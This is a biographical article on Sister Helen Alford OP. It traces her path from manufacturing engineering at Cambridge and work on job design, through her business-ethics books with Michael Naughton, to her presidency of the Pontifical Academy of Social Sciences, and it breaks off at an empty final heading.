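# Sister Helen Alford OP: engineer, Dominican and president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

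## Engineering at Cambridge and entry into the Dominican order

Helen Alford (born 1964) is an English Catholic sister who trained as a manufacturing engineer and has spent most of her career teaching and writing about the ethics of work, business and technology. She belongs to the Dominicans, or Order of Preachers (OP), a Catholic religious order devoted to study and preaching, whose sisters belong to many separate congregations. She is dean of social sciences at the Angelicum, the Dominican-run Pontifical University of St Thomas Aquinas in Rome. She is also president of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, which John Paul II founded in 1994 to apply economics, sociology, law and political science to Catholic social teaching. She became president on 1 April 2023, according to de Carvalho's *An interview with Sr. Helen Alford, OP*. *Sister Helen Alford*, an announcement by the Catholic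 University of Lyon (UCLy) of her lecture planned for October 2026, still lists her in both posts.

Catholic social teaching is the Church's official teaching on work, the economy and politics. It is usually dated from *Rerum Novarum*, an 1891 encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope). "Catholic social thought" also includes the work of scholars. Alford came to both by asking why engineers in factories take such care to use everything a machine can do, but so little care over what a worker can do.

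Alford grew up in a Catholic family in Streatham, south London, and her father taught organic chemistry, she told Marroni (2023) in an interview for the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Catholic-Hierarchy's *Sister Helen Mary Josephine Alford, O. P* gives her birthplace as Croydon, while her own *Curriculum Vitae* (Alford, 2022) gives London. She spent a year at the Michelin tyre factory in Stoke-on-Trent before entering King's College, Cambridge, in 1983. There she took a BA in engineering in 1986, through the Manufacturing Engineering Tripos (a Cambridge degree course), and an MEng in advanced manufacturing technology in 1987. Her MEng project was at a fast-growing maker of catalytic converters that had to move from small batches to high volumes. That July she toured factories in Japan and Korea.

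Later accounts are unclear about the name of her degree. Mayaki (2020), in *Sister Helen Alford*, writes that she graduated in "Management Engineering", and UCLy uses the same phrase for her doctorate. The confusion probably comes from the doctorate, which Alford lists as engineering management.

### The lightbulb factory

Early in her time at Cambridge, and more or less by chance, Alford came across a 1981 article that changed the course of her life. Marroni identifies it as "Engineers and the Work People Do" by Howard Rosenbrock. Rosenbrock, a critic of engineers, was himself an eminent control engineer who worked on the theory of making machines and industrial processes regulate themselves. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society's *Howard Rosenbrock*, he spent fifteen years in industry, moved to Cambridge in 1962 and took a chair in Manchester in 1966. In 1979 he stepped down as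 head of his research centre there to study what automation was doing to society.

Rosenbrock (1981), in *Engineers and the work that people do*, began with a plant that was making electric light bulbs in 1979. The plant produced 800 bulbs an hour, with metallised reflectors. The glass components travelled round on a chain conveyor, and the plant occupied about 30 feet by 10. The room was noisy and drab, but Rosenbrock did not find the conditions otherwise unpleasant. The plant was also quite new, so old machinery could not explain whatever was wrong with the jobs.

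Machines did most of the work, and a few women did what remained. In Marroni's account they repeated one movement every three and a half seconds. (At 800 bulbs an hour, a worker who handled every bulb would have had four and a half, so somebody's memory may have shaved off a second.)

Alford went through the rest of the argument with Sally Axworthy, then British ambassador to the Holy See, who published it in *Holy See* in 2017. If the company asked its engineers to get a robot to do one of these women's jobs, they would see that the robot could do much more than the job requires, and they would try to redesign the system to use more of its capacity. The woman can also do far more than the job requires, yet the same engineers leave the system as it is because redesigning it for her sake does not occur to them. In Axworthy's version, Rosenbrock concludes that engineers who could think about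 people "as if they were robots" would "give them more human work to do".

Engineers can follow Rosenbrock's argument without a theory of human dignity. They only have to apply to people a rule they already apply to machines. But a company that buys a robot pays for everything the robot can do, so idle capacity looks like lost money. When it hires a worker, it pays the going wage for the task, and the abilities she never uses cost it nothing. A manager could therefore accept every step of the argument and still prefer the dull job because it is cheaper. To answer that manager, one has to explain why it matters that a person's abilities go unused, which is more or less the problem Alford met a few years later in her doctorate.

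Rosenbrock and like-minded engineers called their alternative human-centred technology, meaning technology that makes its users' skill more productive instead of replacing it. Rosenbrock's earlier work is a fair example. From about 1968, he and his colleagues wrote software for designing control systems. It replaced the designer's pencil and slide rule with a computer and graphic display, but the designer still did the design work.

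Others in the movement worried about how far the opposite approach had gone. Cooley (1987), in *Human Centred Systems*, argued that the loss of skill was spreading from the shop floor to intellectual work. Badham, in *Human-centred CIM. Informating the design/manufacturing interface*, presented human-centred factory computing as a radical alternative to technology-oriented design and to Taylorism, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor's system of having managers plan the work and workers carry it out. Alford calls the approach she rejects "technocentric". She told de Carvalho that technocentric development puts the machine at the centre and makes society adapt to it.

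### A doctorate on factory cells

Alford stayed at Cambridge, at New Hall, for her doctorate, which she dates to 1987–1992. Her thesis is titled "Cellular Manufacturing, Business Integration and Humanisation of Work". An older faculty biography, which LittleSis reproduces, dates the doctorate to 1993 and describes the thesis as concerning "human-centred technology" and its potential for the "humanisation of work" in manufacturing. She may have finished the thesis in 1992 and received the degree in 1993. The two descriptions are consistent, since she studied the technique of cellular manufacturing with the humanisation of work in mind.

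*Cell design, management and continuous improvement* (Baker, 1997) defines a cellular system as a shop floor organised into groups of dissimilar machines, called cells, each of which produces a group of similar parts, called a part family. According to Baker, the main advantage is that parts travel less, since ideally a part never leaves its cell, though in practice cells are rarely that independent.

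This can change a person's job. For example, a machinist might run a lathe in a workshop that makes pump shafts. In the older layout, all the lathes stand in one part of the building, the milling machines in another and the grinders in a third. A batch of rough shafts arrives on a trolley, he turns them to the right diameter, and the trolley goes on to milling. He may never see a finished shaft, and staff in an office upstairs decide which batch he gets next. In a cell, a lathe, a milling machine and a grinder stand side by side, and he and two colleagues make the whole range of pump shafts from raw bar to finished part. He can learn to use the other two machines, and if his turning causes trouble at the grinder, he hears about it within minutes. The three of them can also decide the order of the week's jobs.

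Workers in a cell can move between machines and decide the order of jobs only if the company lets them. It might instead build the cell purely to cut transport and delivery times, keep each worker on one machine and have a computer set the order of jobs. Metalworking firms in the United States and Germany did something similar in the early 1990s, when they introduced cells with little job rotation within or between them.

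Scheduling is therefore an important part of running a cell, and Alford did some of her first research on it. For nine months she worked on the scheduling system of a "human-centred turning cell" (one built around lathes) at BICC Technologies in Hemel Hempstead, as part of ESPRIT, a European research programme in information technology. She then spent six months on case studies of small engineering firms that used computer-controlled machine tools. From October 1990 to June 1991 she was a research assistant at Cambridge on a cellular manufacturing project that British Aerospace sponsored at Prestwick. Her reports for the company covered the human resource side of cells, the difficulty of integrating them, and logistics.

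News stories, such as Catholic Review's, often mention that she worked in industry before becoming a sister. This is true, but it may suggest a longer career as a practising engineer than she had. Her CV lists the year at Michelin, vacation jobs there, three months at Thomson CSF in Lyon (on a washing-machine assembly line and in the personnel department) and a series of student projects and research placements. It includes no permanent engineering post.

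By 1990 most British engineering firms had introduced manufacturing cells or planned to, though engineers in different countries used the term differently. Alford's article "Cellular Manufacturing: the development of an idea and its application", published in *New Technology, Work and Employment* in spring 1994, covers the idea's history and its use in factories, with survey data and a case study. That autumn she published "Design of a Cellular Manufacturing System: Applying Catholic Social Thought" in a manufacturing journal at the University of St Thomas in Minnesota. She had been unable to discuss Catholic social thought at Cambridge.

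### Why she left engineering

In Our Sunday Visitor's *Dominican sister reflects on women working in the Vatican*, Alford recalled that she could not write her thesis on humanising work without explaining what makes work human. The best answers she could find were in Catholic social thought, so she included them. Her supervisor, whom she calls a very good professor, "did not really know how to deal with it". The department did not try to stop her, but nobody there would discuss it with her. She said it was a good place to work in many ways, but she realised that she could not stay.

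She does not name her supervisor in her CV. Her closest collaborator at the time seems to have been E. Garnsey. They published an article together in 1992 and then studied how small high-technology firms manage their subcontractors, but this does not establish that Garnsey supervised her.

The Catholic text that mattered most to her was John Paul II's encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), published in the same year as Rosenbrock's article. It uses "work" for any human activity, manual or intellectual, whatever its circumstances. *Job Design in the Perspective of Laborem Exercens* (Alford, 2001) shows how an engineer might use the encyclical. Alford wrote it nearly a decade after her thesis, so it reflects her later thinking and is only indirect evidence of what she was telling her supervisor in 1990.

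*Laborem Exercens* gives labour priority over capital. For a factory, Alford argues, this means designing the equipment around the people who will work with it. Businesses mostly do the opposite and slot people in "to fill gaps between machines", which is a good description of the lightbulb plant. She also emphasises John Paul's remark that work bears the signature of the person who does it. People can sign only what they have some control over, so a job has to leave them some freedom. Work results in both a product and a change in the worker, who develops specifically human powers by using them. Alford therefore answers the manager who sees no loss in unused abilities by saying that the loss falls on the worker.

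Alford was wary of the comfortable argument that good jobs are good business anyway. Her example was *Reengineering the Corporation*, the management book by Michael Hammer and James Champy, whose followers recommended teamwork and broader jobs. She agreed that such techniques help people develop at work. But she said Hammer and Champy wanted them for the sake of shareholders, and would recommend splitting jobs into small tasks if that became the way to make money. She made some allowance for Taylor, because he lived through violent business cycles and a firm fighting for survival may put earnings first for a while. But she objected that he made this emergency measure the normal way to run a firm.

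A production engineer would still want to know how much output a healthy firm should give up for a better job, and the priority of labour does not provide a figure. The foundation is also openly theological. Alford starts from Genesis, with human beings made in the image of God and work as a share in God's creative activity, although she notes that John Paul thought the human sciences also supported this view. This may explain her department's silence better than hostility would, since a supervisor who can check a scheduling system has no obvious way to examine a claim about the image of God.

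### The Dominicans

Meanwhile Alford had begun visiting the house of the Dominican friars in Cambridge, where, she told Our Sunday Visitor, she could talk about everything. According to Axworthy, the people there were as interested in these ideas as she was. A lay community lived at the house with the friars, and Alford asked to join it. While living in that community, she came to think that religious life might be for her.

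She may also have been interested in politics. Premier Christian News' *English nun named by the Pope to lead Vatican policy think-tank* calls her a founding member of the Movement for Christian Democracy, a cross-party British political body. She certainly had a connection with it, since she gave its annual Michael Fogarty lecture shortly before her appointment to the presidency. But her founding role is unconfirmed, because only this report mentions it and her CV does not.

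From January to September 1994 Alford was a visiting professor at the University of St Thomas in St Paul, Minnesota. She taught a course on the design of workplace systems for the graduate manufacturing programme and another, "Christian Ethics of Economic Issues", for the theology department. In 1995 she published her first article with Michael Naughton, the co-author of her later books on business.

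In October 1994 she entered the Dominican Sisters of St Catherine of Siena of Newcastle, Natal, a congregation named after a town in what is now the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal. During her two-year novitiate, the period of training before a sister takes vows, she took theology courses at Blackfriars, the Dominican house in Oxford. She also kept up her earlier subjects. By her own record she taught her Cambridge engineering course, "Work, Technology and Society", again in the autumn of 1994, and in 1995 she published an article called "Our Lady the Worker". She also used primary sources to study why certain congregations of Dominican sisters in the United States and South Africa had split from one another, and *New Blackfriars* published the result in October 1996.

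That month she moved to Rome to study for a licence, a postgraduate Church degree, in sacred liturgy at Sant'Anselmo. In January 1999 she changed to the licence in morals at the Angelicum, where she was already teaching. The social sciences faculty there had taken her on as an invited professor in October 1996, and her later courses included one on the history and development of technology. Alford gives a starting date for each licence but no completion date, and the only doctorate on her CV is the one in engineering management.

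## The books on business and work written with Michael Naughton and others

Alford spent most of 1994 at the University of St Thomas in Minnesota, where people were willing to discuss the subject that interested her, as her Cambridge department had not been. Michael Naughton, who had a doctorate in theology and an MBA, taught there in both the theology and management departments. His recent paper on the subject, *A Theological Context of Work from The Catholic Social Encyclical Tradition* (Naughton and Laczniak, 1993), argued that a century of Catholic teaching offers principles and virtues that can direct everyday work towards the common good, meaning the shared conditions and goods through which the members of a community develop together.

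Alford's first publication with Naughton, co-written with the theologian Bernard Brady, argued that neither of the two standard accounts of what a company is for was adequate (Naughton, Alford and Brady 1995). Alford and Naughton developed that criticism into a book, which took them six years, according to the University of St. Thomas. They wrote it partly because they had nothing suitable to teach from. They later explained that scholars of Catholic social thought mostly wrote about the economy as a whole, while many writers on business ethics ignored Catholic sources.

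Alford and Naughton wrote *Managing As If Faith Mattered* (2001) for managers and students, some of them devout, who keep their religion out of their work. In his *New Oxford Review* review, *The Social Purpose of Private Property*, Storck picks out their warning about "spiritualizers", who pray and deal honestly with colleagues but see no connection between their faith and a decision to close a plant.

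### What a firm is for

Under the shareholder model, managers run a company to make its owners as wealthy as possible, while under the stakeholder model they consider the interests of everyone connected with it, such as employees, customers and suppliers. Alford and Naughton thought the stakeholder model was better but still incomplete. They proposed that a firm exists to promote the common good, which includes its workers' development and the good of the wider society.

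An apprenticeship scheme illustrates how this differs from the stakeholder account. A manager who follows the shareholder model asks whether the scheme will be profitable. One who follows the stakeholder model weighs the apprentices' gain against a smaller dividend and perhaps some late deliveries. Alford and Naughton would want the manager to also ask what sort of workers, and what sort of people, the scheme will help to form. They would count the skill and trust that develop on the shop floor as something everyone there has in common, rather than as one group's share.

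The Italian economist Luigino Bruni explained the two distinctions behind this view in a set of four reviews in *Oikonomia*, a journal whose editorial board includes Alford. Foundational goods, such as profit and efficiency, keep a firm in existence. Excellent goods are the human, spiritual and relational development of the people in it. The authors compare the two with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people must eat before they can enjoy philosophy. They also distinguish goods that people divide up from goods that people enjoy by taking part. If one person takes a slice of cake, less remains for the others, but a conversation may improve when somebody joins it.

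Bruni saw a danger in the comparison with Maslow. If profit comes first and human development later, a manager may conclude that it hardly matters how the firm makes its profit. But every decision about production already affects how people at work treat each other. He thought Alford and Naughton implicitly agreed, and he wanted firms to pursue both kinds of good from the start. He also doubted the hierarchy itself, since people can live a long time badly dressed and underfed, but not without meaning and relationships.

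Alford and Naughton follow Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas in treating human development largely as growth in virtue. Their four chapters on practical management each pair a virtue with a social principle. The chapter on job design, for example, pairs prudence, meaning good judgement rather than caution, with subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the lowest level that can make them well. David Lutz, another of the *Oikonomia* reviewers, considered the central place of prudence one of the book's main merits, because he thought most writers on business ethics concentrate on justice and forget that managers spend their days making decisions.

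### Job design and the Reell case

In the chapter on job design, Alford returns to the question she took from the lightbulb factory. She and Naughton ask why production managers have paid so little attention to designing jobs that help people grow. They criticise Frederick Taylor and Adam Smith for judging the division of labour by output alone. Storck called the chapter a good introduction to a subject in its infancy, but complained that it cited John Paul II's earlier philosophy and left out *Laborem Exercens*. His complaint is odd, because Alford and Naughton say the encyclical supplied the chapter's basic tenets. The book has more than seventy pages of notes, so Storck may have missed the references there.

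The best worked example concerns pay, and Naughton described it in the magazine *America* in 2000, before the book came out. Reell Precision Manufacturing, in St Paul, made clutches and hinges for office machines and computers. In 1996 the market wage for its assemblers was $7 an hour, or $14,000 a year. Reell's managers estimated that a living wage in St Paul was $11 an hour, or $22,000 a year. (Naughton's slides for a later talk, *The Power of the Imagination in the Catholic Social Tradition* (2014), give the yearly figure as $22,500, which does not quite match the hourly one.) The managers wanted to pay $11, but if competitors kept paying $7, Reell was likely to lose customers.

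They decided that low pay was a symptom of how the company organised its work. Managers and engineers had made all the decisions about the assembly area. As Catholic World Report's *Making sense of work and leisure in a fragmented imperfect world* (2021) describes, a crew that set up a production line had to wait for an inspector before the line could run at full production, and if the inspector wanted changes, the crew might by then be busy elsewhere. Reell taught the set-up staff to inspect their own work, gave employees the instruments they needed and trusted them to get things right. Set-up times fell, quality improved and the workers needed less supervision.

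Naughton gives the wages but not Reell's other costs, so the other figures here are invented. Suppose ten assemblers on $7 an hour make 80 clutches an hour, and the company spends another $30 an hour on inspection and supervision. The labour cost is $1.25 per clutch. If the company raises everyone to $11 and changes nothing else, the cost rises to $1.75. Now suppose the assemblers do most of the inspection themselves, which cuts the $30 to $10, and the line stops less often and makes 96 clutches an hour. The hourly bill is $120, and each clutch again costs $1.25. Pay has risen by 57 per cent while output has had to rise by only a fifth, but the company still has to find buyers for the extra clutches.

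Reell laid nobody off, so the engineers who had supervised and inspected stayed on the payroll and went back to designing products. The company therefore gained from freeing them only if their designs brought in money. Naughton says they did, because Reell could charge a premium for a better product and also sold more of it. Not every assembler got $11 at once, since new employees without skills started at the market rate. The company undertook to train them up to the living wage, which typically took two or three years.

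The manager in Alford's original puzzle could assume that a worker's unused abilities cost the company nothing. Reell's managers found that they had been losing money on idle lines and engineers' time. This is a more practical answer than the one Alford drew from *Laborem Exercens*, that the loss falls on the worker, and a manager need not be religious to accept it. But it works only where the better job also saves money, and Naughton himself warned that what is right is not always profitable.

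One company's success, as told by a sympathetic author, is also limited evidence, and Reell's co-founder Robert Wahlstedt wrote the book's foreword. Later research offers some support, however. The Upjohn Institute's *Businesses can support higher-paying jobs by giving workers more autonomy* summarises a study by Dylan Nelson, Nathan Wilmers and Letian Zhang. Using American wage records, they found that giving frontline workers more complex or independent jobs can raise productivity and reduce the cost of supervision, which leaves employers more room to raise pay. Before their study, most of the evidence came from case studies like Reell's.

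### Ownership and marketing

Alford and Naughton connect pay with ownership. They take from Aquinas the idea that people may own property privately but should use it for the benefit of all. They conclude that more workers should own part of the company they work for. They mainly discuss employee stock ownership plans, an American arrangement in which a trust holds company shares for employees. They do not expect these plans to transform a company by themselves.

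Peter Davis, who reviewed these chapters for *Oikonomia*, pointed out that an institutional investor spreads its money over many companies, but an employee in such a plan may have both a job and a large part of his or her savings in a single firm, and would lose both if it failed. He also feared that secure employees with shares would become an elite, while everyone else worked for weaker firms on worse terms. Reell seems to have thought the risk worth taking, since the Star Tribune's *Employee-owned Reell Manufacturing is the realization of the founders' hopes in 1970* (2020) describes its staff as employee-owners.

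The marketing chapter has drawn the harshest criticism. Alford and Naughton criticise the "cult of the customer" for encouraging consumerism, and they admit that marketing theory offers no principle for telling useful goods from harmful ones. Storck thought this did not go nearly far enough, and asked whether people need goods they have to be persuaded to buy. He considered the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who was not writing as a Christian, a more Christian critic of advertising than either Alford or Naughton. More broadly, he objected that they accept large companies and the constant invention of new products, whereas he thought Catholics should be moving towards an economy in which individuals own productive property.

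### Competition, unbelievers and the common good

Davis's main objection concerned competition. Alford and Naughton allow that a firm may sometimes pay less than a living wage if the market leaves it no choice. Davis replied that when there are many more workers than jobs, the market will leave many firms no choice, and Christian employers will then have a theological justification for low pay. He cited Robert Owen, whose mill at New Lanark in Scotland made good profits without child labour and provided housing and schools. Owen's reports to Parliament persuaded hardly anyone, and Davis saw little reason to think that today's model employers would do better.

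Naughton had already conceded much of this in *America*. He argued that a firm has no duty to pay wages that would ruin it, because all its employees would then suffer, but that it does have a duty to work towards a living wage, for instance through training. Society must deal with the rest through what John Paul II called "indirect employers", such as governments and unions, which influence pay without hiring the worker. Naughton later gave minimum-wage laws and collective bargaining as examples of how they do this.

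So the model does not survive the strongest competition without help, and its defenders do not say that it does. They argue that managers usually have more freedom than they think. The example of Reell supports this for a maker of specialised parts that could charge more for a better hinge, but it is little evidence about firms whose buyers choose on price alone.

Davis wanted to change the market itself, through trade unions and co-operatives. His example was Britain's Co-operative Bank, which had only about 4 per cent of the retail market but, he said, had pushed larger banks into dropping charges for cash machines. A co-operative is free of investors who demand the highest return, but one that made clutches would still have to match its competitors' prices to keep its customers. Unions and minimum wages seem the better answer to this problem, because they can raise costs for every competitor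 at once, at least within one country.

Davis also observed that people of faith do not control most of the world's organisations. Alford had considered how to talk to everybody else in *The Responsibilities of Theology to Business* (Alford, 2000), a lecture she published before the book came out. She described three approaches and named them after tradesmen. The butcher thinks the economic system needs breaking down and rebuilding on a Christian basis before any useful conversation can start, a view Storck comes close to. The baker states Christian commitments openly, learns from business and adds theology to it like yeast to dough. The imagemaker looks for common ground with people of any belief and cares more about agreeing on a result than on the reasons for it.

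Alford thought the Church needed all three. She expected theologians to be mainly butchers or bakers, and business people to be mainly imagemakers. She saw that imagemakers might dilute the Catholic view beyond recognition, and she relied on the critics to prevent this.

Reell was her example of a baker. Its three founders were evangelical Christians, and some employees disliked the religious language in the company's mission statement, although they accepted its moral principles. Wahlstedt, then president, asked how the company could guarantee those principles once it had dropped the beliefs behind them. He feared that it would turn into a collection of separate interests. They eventually agreed on new wording that still mentioned "our Creator" but left people to work "according to our individual understanding". This suggests that unbelievers can work happily enough in such a firm, but it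 doesn't show that an unbelieving owner would choose to set one up. The argument for that probably has to rest on cases where better jobs pay for themselves.

Bruni raised a more theoretical difficulty. Alford and Naughton want people at work to aim directly at the common good, but it is hard to know what that requires in a particular decision. Bruni did not go as far as the many economists who, following Adam Smith, say that people should pursue their own interests because they know them much better. He took from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico the idea that private interests serve the public only within just institutions. An employer who pays taxes, does not pollute and pays the agreed wages already does a good deal for the common good. More is needed where institutions are bad, and in the many daily choices that no contract can cover.

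He also noticed that the authors do not discuss free riding, in which people enjoy a shared good without helping to provide it. People have to take part in a conversation to enjoy it, but a few people usually bring the pastries and clean up for a party that everyone enjoys. Bruni was content to leave such failures to economists.

The authors answer the problem of knowledge with prudence. They give managers a series of steps for setting a just wage and then say that these "are not a recipe". This is honest, but it leaves two prudent managers free to reach different conclusions, with no obvious way to decide between them. *The Common Good of the Firm in the Aristotelian-Thomistic Tradition* (Sison and Fontrodona, 2012) later offered a more definite account. It defines the common good of a firm as the production of goods and services that people need to flourish, with the firm's members taking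 part through their work. This gives managers more to work with, although they must still decide which products people need.

### Other books and co-authors

*Managing As If Faith Mattered* appeared in Spanish, Russian, Hungarian and Chinese between 2002 and 2007. Alford and Naughton also edited *Rediscovering Abundance* (2006), a collection of essays on wealth and its distribution, with Charles Clark and Steve Cortright. Alford lists it under the title *Rethinking Wealth Creation and Distribution*. In her own chapter, she moves from the single firm to the world economy and argues that a fair global distribution of wealth is itself a public good. She and Clark later wrote a booklet, *Rich and Poor* (2010), and a 2019 article on Pope Francis and economists' views of waste.

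In 2001, Alford and Francesco Compagnoni started a project on what Dominicans had contributed to social ethics in the twentieth century. The first volume of *Preaching Justice* came out in 2007, and a second, on Dominican sisters, in 2016. The two also edited a book in Italian on the foundations of corporate social responsibility (2008). Alford thought the usual foundations were weak. She rejected both the argument that companies should behave well because it pays and the theory that their duties come from a kind of contract between individuals, which she thought could not account for the goods that people in a company share.

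In 2005 she and Alberto Lo Presti also edited *Il carcere degli esclusi* ("The prison of the excluded"), on the conditions of foreigners in Italian prisons. She and Marina Russo edited *In a Different Voice* (2020), on Catholic social thought in Europe, and a 2022 volume on how Catholic universities are coping with secularisation. The 2022 volume came out of a project that began ten years earlier, with case studies of four universities in central and eastern Europe and two in the west.

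### The Vatican document and the Blueprint charity

The most official product of Alford's work with Naughton was *Vocation of the Business Leader*, a short guide from the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, then the Vatican department for social questions. The project began with a seminar in Rome in February 2011, after which the council appointed a committee to write a handbook for business people and those who teach them. Cardinal Peter Turkson, the council's president, presented the guide to a congress of Christian executives in Lyon on 30 March 2012, according to the University of St. Thomas's *St. Thomas Plays a Key Role in “Vocation of the Business Leader”*.

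The fourth edition of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace's *Vocation of the Business Leader* (2014) names Naughton and Alford as the two coordinators and lists seven other contributors, including the German ethicist André Habisch. Ordo Socialis' *Vocation of the Business Leader* confirms that he worked under their direction. But according to slides for a talk on *Vocation of the Business Leader*, Naughton's colleague Robert Kennedy was the principal author of the first draft, and the committee planned ten pages but produced thirty because of its one chief executive.

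The book's ideas are still easy to recognise in the guide. The guide warns business leaders against a "divided life", in which faith and work are kept separate, and calls for workplaces that equip and trust employees. A long note repeats Naughton's position that fierce competition may force an employer to pay less than a living wage. Much of this sounds more like Naughton than Alford, particularly the language about trust, which is close to his description of Reell. One would most expect Alford to have written the job-design material, but the credits do not show who wrote which part.

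Alford also took these ideas to companies with no religious connection. By 2017 she was a senior adviser to A Blueprint for Better Business, which Axworthy describes as a charity that challenges companies to be a force for good. Alford does not mention the post in her CV, but she lists two papers on the initiative, both written with Charles Wookey and Loughlin Hickey. The 2014 paper, also written with Naftali Brawer, is about religion as a resource for rebuilding trust in business. The 2023 paper connects Catholic social teaching with companies that have a purpose beyond profit.

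In Axworthy's account, Alford tells businesses that being sustainable costs them nothing and that customers' trust is good for profits. The Vatican guide similarly asks leaders whether they believe that respecting people's dignity will make their company more profitable. This is surprisingly close to the argument from good business that Alford distrusted in 2001. She may have been acting as an imagemaker, giving companies the reasons they were most likely to accept.

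## The Angelicum and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences

Alford has published all these books while teaching at the Angelicum, and for more than half of her thirty years there she has also run its social sciences faculty. She was first elected dean in May 2001, less than five years after arriving as an invited professor, and served four terms, until 2013. She became a full professor in 2009. By September 2020 she was vice-rector, and in 2021 she became dean again.

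In late 2026 she is president of the Academy and seems also to be dean at the Angelicum, though the evidence for the deanship is thinner. *La presidenta de la Pontificia Academia de Ciencias Sociales* (2026), from the conservative Spanish news site InfoVaticana, calls her president in its report of a talk she gave in Rome on 7 October, at a Vatican meeting on *Amoris Laetitia*, Pope Francis's 2016 document on marriage and the family. She gave the meeting's first meditation, according to Catholic Culture's *Sister Alford at Amoris Laetitia meeting*. The Angelicum called her dean in its notice of her presidency, which UISG's *Sr. Helen Alford, O.P. appointed President of the Pontifical Academy* (2023) reproduces, and the Catholic University of Lyon also called her dean when it announced her lecture for October 2026. Her earlier terms as dean lasted about three years each, so she has presumably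 been re-elected at least once since 2021.

She teaches Catholic social doctrine, business ethics, corporate responsibility, economics and the history of Christian social thought. Since 2020 she has also taught one of the five foundation courses in the John Paul II studies programme at the Angelicum's institute of culture.

Alford told Mayaki in 2020 that she had been trying for almost 25 years to build "transversal knowledge" across the social sciences. She had noticed that university experts in different fields find it hard to talk to each other, while problems such as inequality and social exclusion span several fields. For example, an economist who studies why migrants stay in badly paid jobs might conclude that they need training, while a lawyer at the same university knows that their permits tie them to one employer. Alford had seen an extreme case of this in her own department at Cambridge.

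One practical result was her work with migrants through a programme called STRONG, which gives them a university education, both intellectual and practical, so that they can become "change agents" where they live. She was also preparing a regional programme called Create to spread Catholic social thought. Mayaki gives no student numbers for STRONG, and Create had not yet begun, so his interview is better evidence of her aims than of the results. She saw her appointment to the Academy that year as an extension of the same effort, with a wider range of people to talk to.

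### How the Academy works

John Paul II announced the Academy in December 1991 and founded it on 1 January 1994. In his founding letter, *Socialium Scientiarum* (John Paul II, 1994), he argued that the principles of Catholic social teaching stay the same, but that their application depends on changing circumstances. The Church does not have technical answers to economic and political problems, so it needs constant contact with people who study them. Under the first article of its statutes, the Academy promotes the social sciences and so gives the Church material for developing its teaching.

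EWTN's *Pontifical Academy of Science*, an older summary, describes the same article as promoting these sciences "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church", which would make Church teaching the guide for research. In the Latin text, research informs Church teaching instead, which is closer to what Alford means by putting knowledge at society's service.

The pope appoints between 20 and 40 members. According to the statutes, as quoted in Clerical Whispers' *Leading Chinese political philosopher, Ratzinger scholar named to pontifical academy* (2023), he chooses them for their competence in the social sciences and their "moral integrity". They serve for ten years and need not be Catholic. Mayaki counted 23 members in September 2020. He also writes that members vote in new ones, but their vote is presumably a recommendation, since the pope makes the appointments.

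The pope appoints the president too. The Academy's chancellor since 2022 has been Cardinal Peter Turkson, who presented *Vocation of the Business Leader* in Lyon. He is also chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which covers mathematics and the natural sciences. Both academies are housed in the Casina Pio IV in the Vatican gardens.

The pope can ask the Academy to study a subject, but its members otherwise set their own programme. Each meeting opens with a report on what the Church already teaches about the subject, according to Exaudi's *New Ordinary Member, Academy Social Sciences* (2021), which draws on the Academy's website. The members then look for points where the teaching needs strengthening and use the social sciences to assess it. A meeting on employment, for example, might start with *Laborem Exercens* before economists present their findings. Past subjects include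 globalisation, religious liberty and human trafficking.

The Academy also runs workshops, supports research and publishes its results. Its main publications are the *Acta*, the proceedings of its plenary sessions. Four volumes from 2008 to 2012 listed in the Holy See's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* are each 610 to 708 pages long.

The Academy offers the Church's leaders reflection and advice, according to Catholic News Agency's *British woman appointed by Pope to head Pontifical Academy*. Its volumes are not Church teaching, but a pope can draw on them when he writes an encyclical.

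### Member and president

Pope Francis made Alford a member in 2020. Mayaki dates the appointment to 4 September and Catholic-Hierarchy to 11 August. Neither source explains its date, but a likely explanation is that Francis made the appointment in August and the Vatican published it in September. There is a similar gap for her presidency, which the Vatican announced on 1 April 2023 but GCatholic's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* dates from 20 March.

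Alford succeeded the Italian economist Stefano Zamagni as president. She is the third woman in the post, according to Global Sisters Report's *Pope Francis taps Dominican Sr. Helen Alford to lead Academy*. The American law professor Mary Ann Glendon, a former ambassador to the Holy See, held it from 2004 to 2014, and the British sociologist Margaret Archer held it from 2014 to 2019. Women have led the Academy for all but about four years since 2004.

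When she joined, Alford wanted the Academy to publish much more data about the Catholic Church. She told Mayaki that most people do not know how much of the world's AIDS care the Church provides, or what it does in education and against trafficking. Outsiders would also be able to check such claims if figures were published regularly.

There is little sign so far that the Academy has done this. Its most prominent meetings of 2025 and 2026 were about tax, artificial intelligence and political power. A project from May 2023 comes a little closer, though it concerns research by Catholic institutions rather than the data about them that Alford had asked for. Catholic News Agency's *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences*, a page collecting the agency's stories on the Academy, describes the project as an effort, backed by Pope Francis, to improve research on marriage and the family at Catholic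 universities.

Her other aim was to change how people think about the human person. She told Mayaki that an individualistic idea from economics had come to dominate social relations in general, although "the most crucial factor in our happiness is our network of relationships". Bruni had made much the same point in his review of her and Naughton's book. In another interview that year, quoted by Global Sisters Report, she said that people who promote the common good are not simply being altruistic, because they need relationships too.

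In autumn 2026 Turkson hosted a summit on belonging and social relations at the Casina Pio IV, which fits this aim closely. Boston College's *Formative education, flourishing, and Catholic social doctrine* (2026) traces the summit to *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Francis's successor, Leo XIV, so Alford may have had little influence on it. One conference is also unlikely to change how economists think, and Alford had called this a long-term aim.

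She has had more success in bringing outsiders to the Academy. In June 2025 a report calling for financial reforms to relieve the global debt crisis was presented there. On 3 July, just after a United Nations conference on development finance in Seville, the American economist Jeffrey Sachs led a session at the Academy on views of co-operation between states in the world's religions, according to Athena Research Center, a Greek research institute. The largest of these meetings was in February 2025.

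### The dialogue on tax justice

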